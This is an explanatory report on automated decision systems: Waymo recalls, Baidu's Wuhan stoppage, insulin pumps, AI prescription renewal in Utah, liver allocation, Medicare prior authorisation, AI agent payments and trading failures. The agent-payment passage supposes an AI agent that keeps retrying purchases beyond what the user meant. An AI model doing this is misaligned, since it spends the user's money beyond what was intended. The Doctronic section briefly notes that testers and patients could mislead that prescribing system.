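An analysis in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company put more cars on the road, even though its crash rate per million miles was falling.

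The evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile on city streets is strong, though the exact size of the reduction is uncertain. There is much less evidence about deaths, which are rarer than serious injuries, or about freeways. Crash rates also leave out dangerous behaviour that does not end in a crash, and most of Waymo's recent recalls concern such behaviour.

### What the recalls reveal about the chain

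Recalled driverless cars rarely have to go to a garage. US law requires a manufacturer to notify the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, of a safety defect even if it has already fixed it, as NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* explains. Waymo writes the notices that NHTSA publishes, so they give the company's own account of what went wrong. In the notices on school buses, flooding and the first freeway problem, Waymo doesn't say whether the faulty software was learned or hand-written.

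The 2025 Waymo recall that NBC Washington describes concerned sensing and perception. The software sometimes failed to detect thin barriers such as chains and gates, which led to at least seven low-speed crashes. A similar problem may have caused a Waymo car to run a red light in Dallas in 2026. The company told FOX 4 that the signal looked "heavily dimmed" from the car's lane (*Waymo robotaxi runs red light at busy Dallas intersection*).

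A recall filed on 19 November 2026 involved a Waymo car that failed to keep track of an officer directing traffic. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes the crash behind the recall, which happened on 8 May. The car stopped when the officer signalled it to. Cross-traffic then hid the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the car moved off into the path of a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. AutoSpies is a car-enthusiast site, but a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, confirms that the car had followed the officer's directions before it lost sight of the officer.

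Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces a federal crash report that appears to cover the same collision. The federal report places the car in Austin, moving at 8 mph, and lists no injuries. The car had recognised the officer and obeyed, but it wrongly treated the instruction as over once the officer was out of view. A human driver would normally wait for a new signal.

US drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and stay stopped until the lights go off. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces Waymo's failure to do so to an update that changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. The cars already had a feature that made them move out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. After the update, the software sometimes treated a stopped Waymo as blocking the bus, and the car drove on.

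A new prediction can change what a car does even if nobody has edited its planner. In an invented example, the planner assigns a penalty of 50 to blocking a priority vehicle and 10 to moving past the bus. If the probability that the car is in the way is p, waiting has an expected penalty of 50p, so the car waits only while p is below 0.2. If an update raises the estimate of p from 0.05 to 0.4 in the same scene, the car moves past the bus. The planner's flaw existed before the update but had no effect until the predictions changed.

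Waymo changed the software so that it would no longer prioritize clearing the way over its duty to stay stopped. All 3,067 affected cars had the fix by 17 November 2025. Waymo linked the defect to 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

Violations continued after the fix. The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin* describes a video from 19 December in which a Waymo car slowed near a school bus without fully stopping while an adult and a child crossed in front of it. The recall notice had described cars that stopped, or were stopping, and then set off too early. The December car may have had a different fault, which would explain why the repair did not help.

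In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had finished the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. NHTSA has not yet established what caused the later incidents.

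On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio, Texas. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, but its planning system slowed it down when it should have stopped it. The car drove in, and The Washington Times (2026) reports that the flood swept it away. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles.

Waymo first limited what the system was allowed to do, without fixing the planner. On the day of the incident, the company used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads when and where the flood risk was higher. These limits were not enough, and in May, after videos showed two Waymo cars stopping in floodwater in Atlanta, the company suspended service in six cities, as Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety*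 reports.

### Closed freeway lanes

The freeway failures involved both perception and planning, and they recurred after a repair. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes 13 entries into construction zones. Six happened in Phoenix in April, when cars failed to recognise signs closing a ramp and drove past them. The other seven were in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, when cars drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo attributed the May entries to its software failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

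One passenger, Elliot Slade, said his robotaxi sped up in a construction zone in May with police behind it. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* quotes an interview in which he recalled saying "We're done. This is it" to his fiancée.

Waymo took its cars off freeways on 19 May and decided in June to recall 3,871 vehicles. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them more priority and slowed the car if it might be in one. Freeway trips resumed on 25 June.

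The entries resumed in the autumn. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), citing the next recall notice, reports that Waymo counted eight between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November the company changed its software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, but three days later three more cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones. An operator can keep cars away only from closures it knows about, so a car that meets an unexpected closure still has to recognise the cones and stay out.

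The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state, banned Waymo's driverless cars from all freeways on 11 November. It cited two incidents, which The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* dates to 5 and 6 November. In the first, three cars drove into an active construction zone. In the second, a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were conducting a traffic break. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, describes this as a manoeuvre in which a patrol car weaves slowly across all lanes with its lights on to hold back traffic behind it. A robotaxi could detect such a car and still misread what it was doing, so the fault was most likely in prediction, though this is an inference from the video and not an official finding.

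The DMV said the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The DMV will review the freeway ban once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo also suspended freeway trips in other states but kept operating on surface streets.

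On 19 November Waymo filed a recall for closed lanes alongside the one for manual traffic control. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that each recall appears to cover the entire driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles. Waymo kept its vehicles off freeways while it worked on a software remedy for the closed lanes. None of the 11 autumn entries into closed lanes caused a collision or injury, so they would barely show up in crash statistics, even those that included freeways. The people most at risk were construction workers standing in lanes they believed were closed.

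### What a shared fleet changes

Robotaxis with the same software share its defects, whereas human drivers make different mistakes, and one driver's bad habit does not spread overnight to thousands of others. The seven cars that entered closed lanes on 18 May are an example of a common-cause failure, in which several components fail at once because they share a fault, input or supplier.

A large fleet also encounters rare situations regularly. Waymo's cars drive more than 4 million miles a week, so they would encounter a situation that arises once every million miles about four times a week. A person who drives 10,000 miles a year would encounter it about once a century. Engineers therefore get more examples to learn from, but there are also more occasions when a defect could hurt someone.

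Software updates can spread defects as well as fix them. A release sent to the whole fleet in September 2025 caused the school-bus problem. Two months later, another release delivered the fix to every affected car in 12 days. No population of human drivers could be retrained that fast, but engineers have to notice a problem, find its cause and test a change before they can send out an update.

| Problem | First known event | Update on every affected car | Days between |
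|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | 22 September 2025 | 17 November 2025 | 56 |
| Freeway construction zones | 11 April 2026 | 29 June 2026 | 79 |
| Manual traffic control | 8 May 2026 | 6 November 2026 | 182 |

The first two of these updates did not end the incidents. Restricting where the cars may drive is much faster than repairing the software, as the same-day limits after the San Antonio flood showed, and a complete withdrawal from freeways does not depend on the car recognising anything. Such limits are therefore a useful emergency measure while a fleet operator works on a repair, if they cover a wide enough area.

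### The mass stoppage in Wuhan

A shared fault can also stop many cars at once. On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese technology company Baidu stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan. Police blamed a "system failure" and reported no injuries, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. Passengers could open the doors, but some were afraid to step out into heavy traffic. Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* puts Baidu's fleet in the city at more than 1,000 driverless cars, so about a tenth of it may have stopped. Waymo cars had stalled in a similar way during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025.

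*萝卜快跑武汉"趴窝"百日* (2026), a commentary published on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 100 days after the stoppage, attributes it more specifically to the cars losing contact with Baidu's cloud platform. This triggered a "minimum risk" strategy of stopping where they were, including on main ring roads. Drivers behind could not always avoid them, and several rear-end collisions followed. One passenger was stranded on an elevated road for nearly two hours, and neither the car's emergency button nor its screen phone brought effective help.

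If that account is right, the fallback worked as designed. The designers' mistake was to make every car that lost its connection respond in the same way, regardless of what road it was on or how many other cars were stopping at the same time. A car with working sensors and brakes might have driven on to a safer place without the cloud.

A draft mandatory national standard in China, completed in June 2026, would require the car's own system to choose a reasonable response when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. San Vicente (2026) reports in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* that China began authorising robotaxis again in July after a suspension of several months.

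## When does medical software treat a patient or decide who gets care?

Like a driverless car, an automated insulin pump repeatedly measures, predicts and acts without anyone approving each action, though it works more slowly and on one person's body. A mistake can injure the wearer within hours. Other medical software acts through records. It may send a prescription to a pharmacy, rank patients for a donor organ or help an insurer decide whether to pay for treatment.

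### Automated insulin delivery

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which damages the body over years and can become an emergency within days, while too much can cause confusion, seizures or death the same day. In an automated insulin system, a sensor under the skin sends a glucose reading to a pump every few minutes. Software forecasts glucose levels, calculates a dose and makes the pump deliver it. In many systems, called hybrids, the wearer still has to enter meals.

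In its simplest form, the dose that corrects a high reading is

dose = (G − T)/S − I,

where G is the glucose level and T is the target, both in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). S is how far one unit of insulin lowers glucose, and I is the insulin from earlier doses that has not yet acted.

Suppose G is 180, T is 110, S is 50 and no earlier insulin is active. The dose is 1.4 units. Insulin takes hours to work fully, so five minutes later the sensor still shows about 180. Software that did not subtract I would give another 1.4 units, and after six readings it would have given 8.4 units, enough to lower glucose by 420 mg/dL. Subtracting I makes the second dose zero. Designers also cap the size of automatic doses.

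Engineers generally write these dosing rules by hand rather than training software to learn them, as they do for a robotaxi's perception. One common design, model predictive control, uses a mathematical model of the body to compare possible doses before choosing one. *Comparison Between Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery System (the Artificial Pancreas) and Sensor-Augmented Pump* tested it on 36 adults, who spent 12 days with automated dosing and 12 days setting their own doses. Automation raised the time their blood sugar was in the target range from 61% to 69% and cut the time it was too low from 3.5% to 1.6%. The automated system ran only 90.2% of the time, so wearers needed a fallback for the rest.

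The main trial of Tandem's Control-IQ, a commercial product, lasted six months and involved 168 people aged 14 or over. *New closed-loop insulin systems*, a review, reports that the share of time glucose stayed in the target range rose from 61% to 71% with Control-IQ, or about 2.4 more hours a day, and remained at 59% in the comparison group. The comparison group also had pumps and sensors, so the difference comes mainly from the automation. The Control-IQ group also spent less time with low glucose.

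Later evidence supports the first result better than the second. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy* pooled seven randomised trials and found that time in range rose by 11.75 points, but low glucose during the day did not change significantly. *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology* followed more than 9,000 users, whose glucose was low only about 1% of the time. The median user kept the automation on 94% of the time. That analysis compared users with their own earlier readings. It included only people with enough sensor data, so it may leave out those who struggled with the system.

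Severe events are too rare for these trials to compare well between groups. *Improvement in Glucometric Outcomes After Control-IQ Initiation* cites a 13-week trial in 102 children aged two to six. The 68 children with automated dosing had two episodes of severe low glucose and the other 34 had one, which is the same rate.

### When the sensor is wrong

A correct dose calculation can still cause harm if the reading is wrong. In the table below, both wearers have the same target and sensitivity as before, and neither eats or exercises.

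| | Accurate sensor | Sensor reads 70 mg/dL too high |
|---|---|---|
| True glucose at the start | 180 | 110 |
| Reading at the start | 180 | 180 |
| Dose | 1.4 units | 1.4 units |
| True glucose afterwards | 110 | 40 |
| Reading afterwards | 110 | 110 |

A level of 40 mg/dL is dangerously low, but the software receives the same numbers in both cases, so it does not react. A low-glucose alarm that uses the same sensor does not sound either.

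A cap on doses slows the effect of the sensor error but doesn't remove it. If the software is limited to half the calculated correction, the first dose takes the second wearer from 110 to 75, which is still safe. The sensor then reads 145, so once the first dose has worn off, the software gives another 0.35 units and glucose falls to 57.5. The cap gives the wearer more time to notice symptoms or check with a finger-prick test, which doesn't depend on the faulty sensor.

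In 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued an early alert about some of Abbott's FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus glucose sensors, which gave falsely low readings. Wearers who believed the readings might eat too much carbohydrate or skip insulin they needed. By 14 November 2025 Abbott had reported 736 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the problem. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA flags Abbott glucose sensors after deaths, injuries* reports that about 3 million sensors were affected in the US and that all the deaths happened in other countries.

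Reports had associated the fault with 860 injuries by 7 January 2026, according to FOX 13 News' *FDA*, but they do not prove that it caused each one. The FDA gave the recall its most serious classification, Class I, as AHA's *FDA issues most serious recall for certain glucose monitor sensors* reports. The alert also describes decisions by people, so the count does not measure failures in automated dosing. An automated pump with the same false reading would also wrongly hold back insulin. Abbott blamed a manufacturing problem, which makes this a common-cause failure.

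### AI prescription renewal in Utah

Utah allows Doctronic, a health technology company, to let an AI system renew prescriptions. The system is based on a large language model, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). The permission comes from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft" in its title. The state agreed not to enforce certain licensing rules against the company for 12 months.

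The agreement lists 192 drugs, including common treatments for blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It also lists blood thinners and a drug for irregular heartbeat, which can do serious harm if a patient's condition has changed. The system cannot start a treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Doctronic also left out injectable drugs.

A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a US network for prescription data, and sends the case to a physician if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose. It then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. If the answers fit its guidelines, it approves a 30-, 60- or 90-day supply. If the answers conflict or are complicated, it must pass the case to a physician. The patient or pharmacist can also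 ask for a physician at any point.

The agreement reduces physicians' involvement in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | A sample of 5–10% each month |

Press accounts describe these terms differently. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* puts the first threshold at 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase as a review of only 10% of cases.

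The largest change in authority comes between the first two phases. In phase one, the AI needs a physician's approval, while in phase two, a physician may discover a mistake only after the patient has the pills. Moving to phase two also requires little evidence about rare errors. A mistake that affects one patient in 1,000 has a 78% chance of not occurring among the first 250 patients.

Utah's Department of Commerce has released results from the pilot's first five months, all in phase one, according to the technology news site TechTarget. Fierce Healthcare reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and considered 31% of the escalations too cautious. Out of 100 requests, that makes about 65 renewals that the physicians accepted, six or seven that they questioned, and nine escalations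 that they thought unnecessary.

The results also include a higher figure of 97%, which counts renewals that either the first physician or a second one found appropriate. The second physician reviewed only the cases where the first had asked for more information. Rechecking only these cases can raise the agreement rate but not lower it, because no one rechecks renewals that the first physician may have approved by mistake. The physicians also work for Doctronic, and the sample was small. The state has started an independent review.

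About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated its system's disagreements with physicians as moderate risk at most. Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone could exploit by deliberately misleading the system. The office judged that existing safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely, but it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

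Supporters point to a shortage of care. All but five of Utah's counties have too few primary-care physicians in at least part of their area, and doctors often renew routine prescriptions without speaking to the patient. Doctronic charges $4 for a renewal and is available at any hour. The company also cites a study in which its AI's treatment plans matched clinicians' in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. But Doctronic's founders co-wrote the study, and urgent care is a different task from deciding whether a long-term treatment still suits a patient.

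Physician groups have objected on safety grounds. The chief executive of the American Medical Association warned that using AI without physician input poses serious risks to patients and clinicians. Becker's Hospital Review also reports concerns that the AI could miss subtle clinical signs or drug interactions, and that patients with substance use disorders could manipulate it to obtain medicines. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called on the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), saying physicians were still reviewing every renewal. That answer applies to phase one, but the board's concern about AI acting without enough clinical oversight applies more strongly to the later phases. The board's role is only advisory, and the state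 can change or cancel the pilot at any time.

Doctronic has malpractice insurance for the AI, but courts have not yet worked out whether the company would bear the same responsibility for a harmful renewal as a doctor who signs a prescription, according to Michelle Mello, a health law professor quoted in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026).

Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three more pilots in Utah, announced in October. One, run by Nolla Health, lets an AI choose a patient's first acne prescription from photographs of the face. In the first phase, two physicians review every prescription. To advance, the system must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and miss no case that required it to stop or call a physician. Doctronic's renewals would fail the 95% test if agreement were measured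 against the first physician's opinion but pass if it were measured after the second look, so when an AI gains more authority can depend on how the regulator counts agreement.

### Ranking patients for donor livers

A donor liver can go to only one person or, occasionally, two, whereas a prescription for one patient usually takes nothing from another. The UK began matching livers to adults on a national list in 2018, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*. An algorithm called the Transplant Benefit Score sets the order in which most patients receive offers.

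Two statistical models produce the score. Allen, Taylor and colleagues explain in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that one predicts survival on the waiting list and the other predicts survival after a transplant. The score is the difference between the two predictions over five years. People chose the form of the models, but the weights are learned from records of past UK patients.

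Suppose patient A is expected to live for one of the next five years without a transplant and four with it, while patient B is expected to live for 3.5 years without it and 4.8 with it. A gains 3 years and B gains 1.3, so A gets the offer. If B is much younger and likely to live for decades after a transplant, the calculation still leaves out every year after the fifth. A five-year limit can therefore favour older, sicker patients even if every prediction is right.

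The scheme shifted livers from younger to older patients. After its introduction, death rates became more equal across ages, and fewer people died in the short term while waiting. The website agediscrimination.info reports that younger patients had always waited longer and that the gap has continued to widen. Both results can be true, and whether they are an improvement depends on how much weight society gives to preventing deaths soon compared with adding years of life later.

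Critics have also questioned individual scores. In *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, a 2023 letter to The Lancet, Attia, Rowe and colleagues argued that patients and clinicians need to be able to understand the basis of allocation decisions. The calculation uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, so few could check a score by hand. Ian Rowe also sat on the NHS Blood and Transplant working group that updated the estimates behind the score.

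Transplant teams can refuse a liver that the scheme offers, and a national appeals panel can consider patients who do not meet the normal criteria for joining the list. A team's refusal stops one transplant but does not let the team change the national ranking. It is hard to tell from refusals alone how often teams overrule the score, because a surgeon may refuse a liver over its condition without disagreeing with the ranking.

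### Predictions of how long care should last

Insurers can use similar predictions to decide when to stop paying for care. After an operation, for example, an older patient may need several weeks in a nursing home. A model compares the patient with earlier patients and predicts a stay of 16 days. Staff can use that prediction to plan the discharge, but the insurer can also use it to set the date when payment ends.

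Even an accurate prediction of how long patients need care can be a bad limit on coverage. If the median for similar patients is 16 days, half of them need longer, and an insurer that stopped paying on day 16 would cut them off too early. The insurer's records would then show shorter stays, and a model trained on those records would underestimate how much care patients need, since some left only because payment had stopped.

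Many older people in the US get Medicare, their public health insurance, through private insurers under an arrangement called Medicare Advantage. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* reports that some of these insurers already use AI when deciding whether to approve treatment. The insurers argue that AI helps clinicians decide and reduces paperwork. Patient advocates say AI tools alone have made some of the decisions.

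Clinicians at the insurer can overrule a prediction, and patients can appeal. An analysis in The Hertel Report's *Prior authorization troubles persist as WISeR model faces scrutiny* found that people appealed only 7% of denied claims and that two-thirds of those appeals succeeded. The data were limited and covered insurers' denials made with or without AI.

At those rates, 1,000 denials lead to 70 appeals and about 47 reversals. People are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, so these reversals don't show that two-thirds of all denials are wrong. Some of the 930 denials that weren't appealed may also be wrong, because a patient may give up if they are ill or can't wait. A low appeal rate is therefore poor evidence that an automated decision is accurate.

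### Medicare's test of AI-assisted approval

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, has rarely required prior authorisation, meaning an insurer's approval before treatment. On 1 January 2026 it began testing AI-assisted authorisation in six states through a programme called WISeR. Private companies review requests for selected services, including skin substitutes for wounds, implanted nerve stimulators and some knee surgery. The review covers services from 15 January onwards, according to *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare.

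Particle.news' *Medicare to Test AI-Screened Prior Authorization in Six States Starting in 2026* reports that an appropriately licensed clinician, not the software, must decide any denial, and that emergency care is exempt. It also reports critics' concern that the companies have a reason to deny more care, whether or not the AI is accurate, because their pay depends partly on savings. The useful measure of the clinicians' review would be how often they approve requests the software marked for denial.

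A patient's own doctor has less power to reverse the decision. According to DLA Piper (2026), a provider can appeal only after performing the service and submitting a claim, which means risking not being paid. If the provider won't take that risk, the patient gets neither the treatment nor an appeal.

Supporters emphasise speed. The chief medical officer of Cohere Health, which reviews prior authorization requests, said most approved requests are answered the same day, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. That claim excludes requests that reviewers denied or returned for more documents, where long delays are most likely. The programme's early approval rates were lower than those in Medicare Advantage, where insurers fully or partly approved more than 92% of requests in 2024. The programme's managers expected some difference at the start, and Cohere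 expects approvals to rise as doctors learn what documents to send.

Providers describe a slower process. RISE Health's *Medicare WISeR prior authorization pilot program causing care delays* reports high initial denial rates and extra visits for elderly patients only to strengthen their paperwork. *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, from Sen. Cantwell's office, reports longer waits, using data from 16 hospitals in Washington State. None of the parties is neutral, since the senator opposes the programme, the hospitals lose income when Medicare denies a claim, and Cohere has an equally clear interest in good results.

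The possible savings are also uncertain. *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model*, from the health policy research organisation KFF, projects only a modest effect in the first year. Skin substitutes account for most of the spending under review, and rising prices have driven much of the increase. Refusing unnecessary treatments can reduce the number Medicare pays for, but not the price of each one.

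### Software that changes after approval

Most of these systems will change after they enter use. In the US, the maker of a medical device normally needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. That rule is harder to apply to a machine-learning model that its maker wants to retrain every few months than to a pump that gets a new motor every few years.

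In 2022, Congress also allowed the FDA to authorise changes before a manufacturer makes them. The manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which lists the intended changes, assesses their risks, and explains how the company will test each one and what results it must achieve. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can release updates that follow it without another application. A change outside the plan may need a new review.

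A glucose forecast could qualify if the plan allowed retraining on new sensor data and required the new version to predict low glucose at least as well as the old one. If a pump were approved only for adults, extending it to small children would be a different use and would not fit such a plan. The approach depends on the company choosing the right tests in advance. The update that made Waymo's cars pass stopped school buses shows how a change in prediction can cause errors in a part of the system that nobody edited.

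The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene in Utah's prescription pilot, and the state's agreement waives no federal law. Doctronic's co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals after physicians found some escalations too cautious. Tuning might spare patients unnecessary delays, but the new version might also approve some cases that the old one rightly escalated. The 91% agreement rate would describe a version no longer in use, so Utah would need new results before reducing physician review.

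Software that helps insurers decide whose care to cover mostly falls outside FDA regulation. US law excludes software for administrative work, such as processing claims or determining eligibility for benefits, from its definition of a medical device. An insurer can therefore generally retrain a coverage model without asking the FDA, even though a much smaller change to an insulin pump might need the agency's approval.

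## How do automated financial decisions move money, and what can stop them?

Trading firms, brokers and banks use software that can commit large sums faster than a person can read a screen. A wrong decision is easiest to stop before it binds another party, which happens at different stages in a trade, a forced sale and a payment.

### From a signal to a settled trade

Suppose a trading firm's model predicts that a share priced at $50 will rise by 20 cents in the next minute. Other software turns this prediction, called a signal, into an order to buy 1,000 shares for no more than $50.05 each. A broker's systems check the order against the firm's limits and pass it to an exchange, which keeps a list of offers to buy and sell. One seller is offering 600 shares at $50.02 and another is offering 700 at $50.04. The exchange matches the order with all 600 shares from the first seller and 400 from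 the second, and the firm now owes $50,028.

The firm can cancel the order until it is matched, but after that neither side can withdraw alone. If the price drops to $49.80, the firm can sell the shares for $49,800, but this is a second trade and leaves the firm with a $228 loss. An exchange can cancel trades made at obviously mistaken prices, but not trades that merely followed a bad forecast.

A matched trade binds the firm, so it can't change its mind before the money moves. A clearing house usually steps in between the two sides, so that each deals with the clearing house instead of a stranger. At settlement, normally the next business day for US shares, the shares go to the buyer's account and the cash to the seller's. Once settlement is final, only a new transaction can move them back.

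### When a broker sells without asking

An investor who borrows to buy shares can lose them through a decision that her broker's software makes. Suppose she puts in $50,000, borrows another $50,000 and buys shares worth $100,000. The broker requires her own stake to be at least 25% of the shares' value, V. Her stake is V minus the loan, so the software issues a margin call, a demand for more money, when

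(V − 50,000)/V < 0.25,

which happens once V falls below about $66,667.

When her shares are worth $64,000, her stake is $14,000 and the broker requires $16,000. She can pay in the missing $2,000. If she doesn't, the software sells shares to repay part of the loan. It has to sell $8,000 worth, four times the shortfall, because a sale reduces the holding and the loan by the same amount and leaves her stake at $14,000.

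An investor can stop an automated sale of her shares only before the order finds a buyer. Many contracts let the broker sell without waiting for her to respond, so she may have no time at all. If the price recovers an hour later, she has to pay the higher price to get the shares back.

### Payments by AI agents

In *The Mills Review*, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) predicts that AI tools for consumers will move from making recommendations to carrying out financial tasks. Some payment schemes designed for such tools since 2025 rely on a signed mandate, a digital record of what the user has authorised. The mandate's cryptographic signature shows who approved it and whether anyone has altered it since.

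A user might sign a mandate that lets an agent buy one train ticket from London to Newcastle for Friday, costing no more than £120. The agent compares tickets, picks one at £95 and sends the mandate to the seller with the order. A payment company checks that the signature is valid, the price is within the limit, the mandate hasn't expired and the agent hasn't already used it. If all the checks pass, the user's bank approves the payment and the seller issues the ticket.

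The signature proves that the user granted the authority, but not that the agent used it well. If the user wanted a morning train but the mandate named only the date, a ticket for 11 p.m. would pass every check. A mandate that limits the price of each purchase but not the number of purchases is more dangerous, because an agent that keeps retrying could spend £95 again and again.

The last chance to cancel comes at a different point for each kind of decision.

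| Decision | Last point at which one side can cancel alone | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Share order | Before the exchange matches it | Trading back at the new price, or asking the exchange to cancel an obvious error |
| Margin call | Before the forced sale finds a buyer | Buying the shares back at the new price |
| Agent's card payment | Before the bank approves it | A refund or a formal dispute |
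| Agent's instant bank transfer | Before the bank sends it | The recipient's cooperation, or compensation |

Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Financial Policy Committee, the Bank of England body that monitors threats to the financial system, found open questions about liability and compensation for AI agents' mistakes. Banks would also need to establish which agent started a transaction, who it was acting for and what authority it had. Some institutions already restrict outside agents' access to customers' accounts.

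Four UK regulators, including the FCA, said in October 2026 that an organisation that deploys an AI agent remains responsible for obeying the law, however autonomous the agent is. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) also reports that applications to the FCA's testing programmes include several pilots of agent payments. The FCA plans a framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026).

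### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main US share indices were already more than 4% below the previous day's close when they fell another 5–6% within minutes and then rebounded almost as quickly. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the US futures regulator (CFTC) and securities regulator (SEC).

At 2:32 p.m. a large investor had started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, futures that follow the S&P 500 share index. Mother Jones (2010) names the investor as Waddell & Reed Financial of Kansas. The program set its selling rate at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time".

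That rule can create a feedback loop. If traders exchange 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program tries to sell 900 in the next, and if volume rises to 50,000, it tries to sell 4,500. But high volume doesn't always mean many people want to buy, since fast traders can pass the same contracts back and forth. The program could therefore sell faster just as real buyers became scarce.

The futures contracts were worth over $4 billion, according to *Crash Cart*, a statement by CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010). Within minutes, arbitrageurs, who trade on price gaps between markets, had spread the shock to other markets. Chilton nevertheless concluded that there was no single culprit, because bad economic news from Europe had unsettled the market all day and sellers were already struggling to find buyers. Futures prices stopped falling after an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading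 for five seconds.

The selling program followed a fixed rule, so the crash is not an example of a learned model failing. It shows how software can do damage by relying on a poor measure, in this case using trading volume to judge whether there were willing buyers. A learned program could pick up the same measure from records of calm days, when volume and the number of willing buyers tend to rise together. The crash doesn't show how likely that is, and a learned program that took price into account might have slowed its selling.

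### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a US broker, lost more than $460 million in 2012 through a fault in its own software. In late July the firm incorrectly installed new code in the program that routed customers' orders to exchanges. According to Advisor.ca, the program still contained an old function that Knight no longer meant to use. When the market opened on 1 August, certain orders triggered that function, which could not detect when an order was complete, so the router kept sending more orders.

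The router was processing 212 small customer orders, according to the SEC's order against Knight. In 45 minutes it made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering over 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold about $3.15 billion of others it did not own.

Those totals come to nearly 19,000 trades for each customer order, but only about 100 shares per trade. A limit on the size of a single order would probably not have stopped most of these trades. A running count of the shares bought for each customer, or a cap on the firm's total position, would have caught the fault early. Knight had a tool for monitoring its risk, but according to Quimbee's case summary, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, the tool was not linked to order entry. Orders did not stop automatically when the firm exceeded its capital thresholds,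 and they continued while staff looked for the problem.

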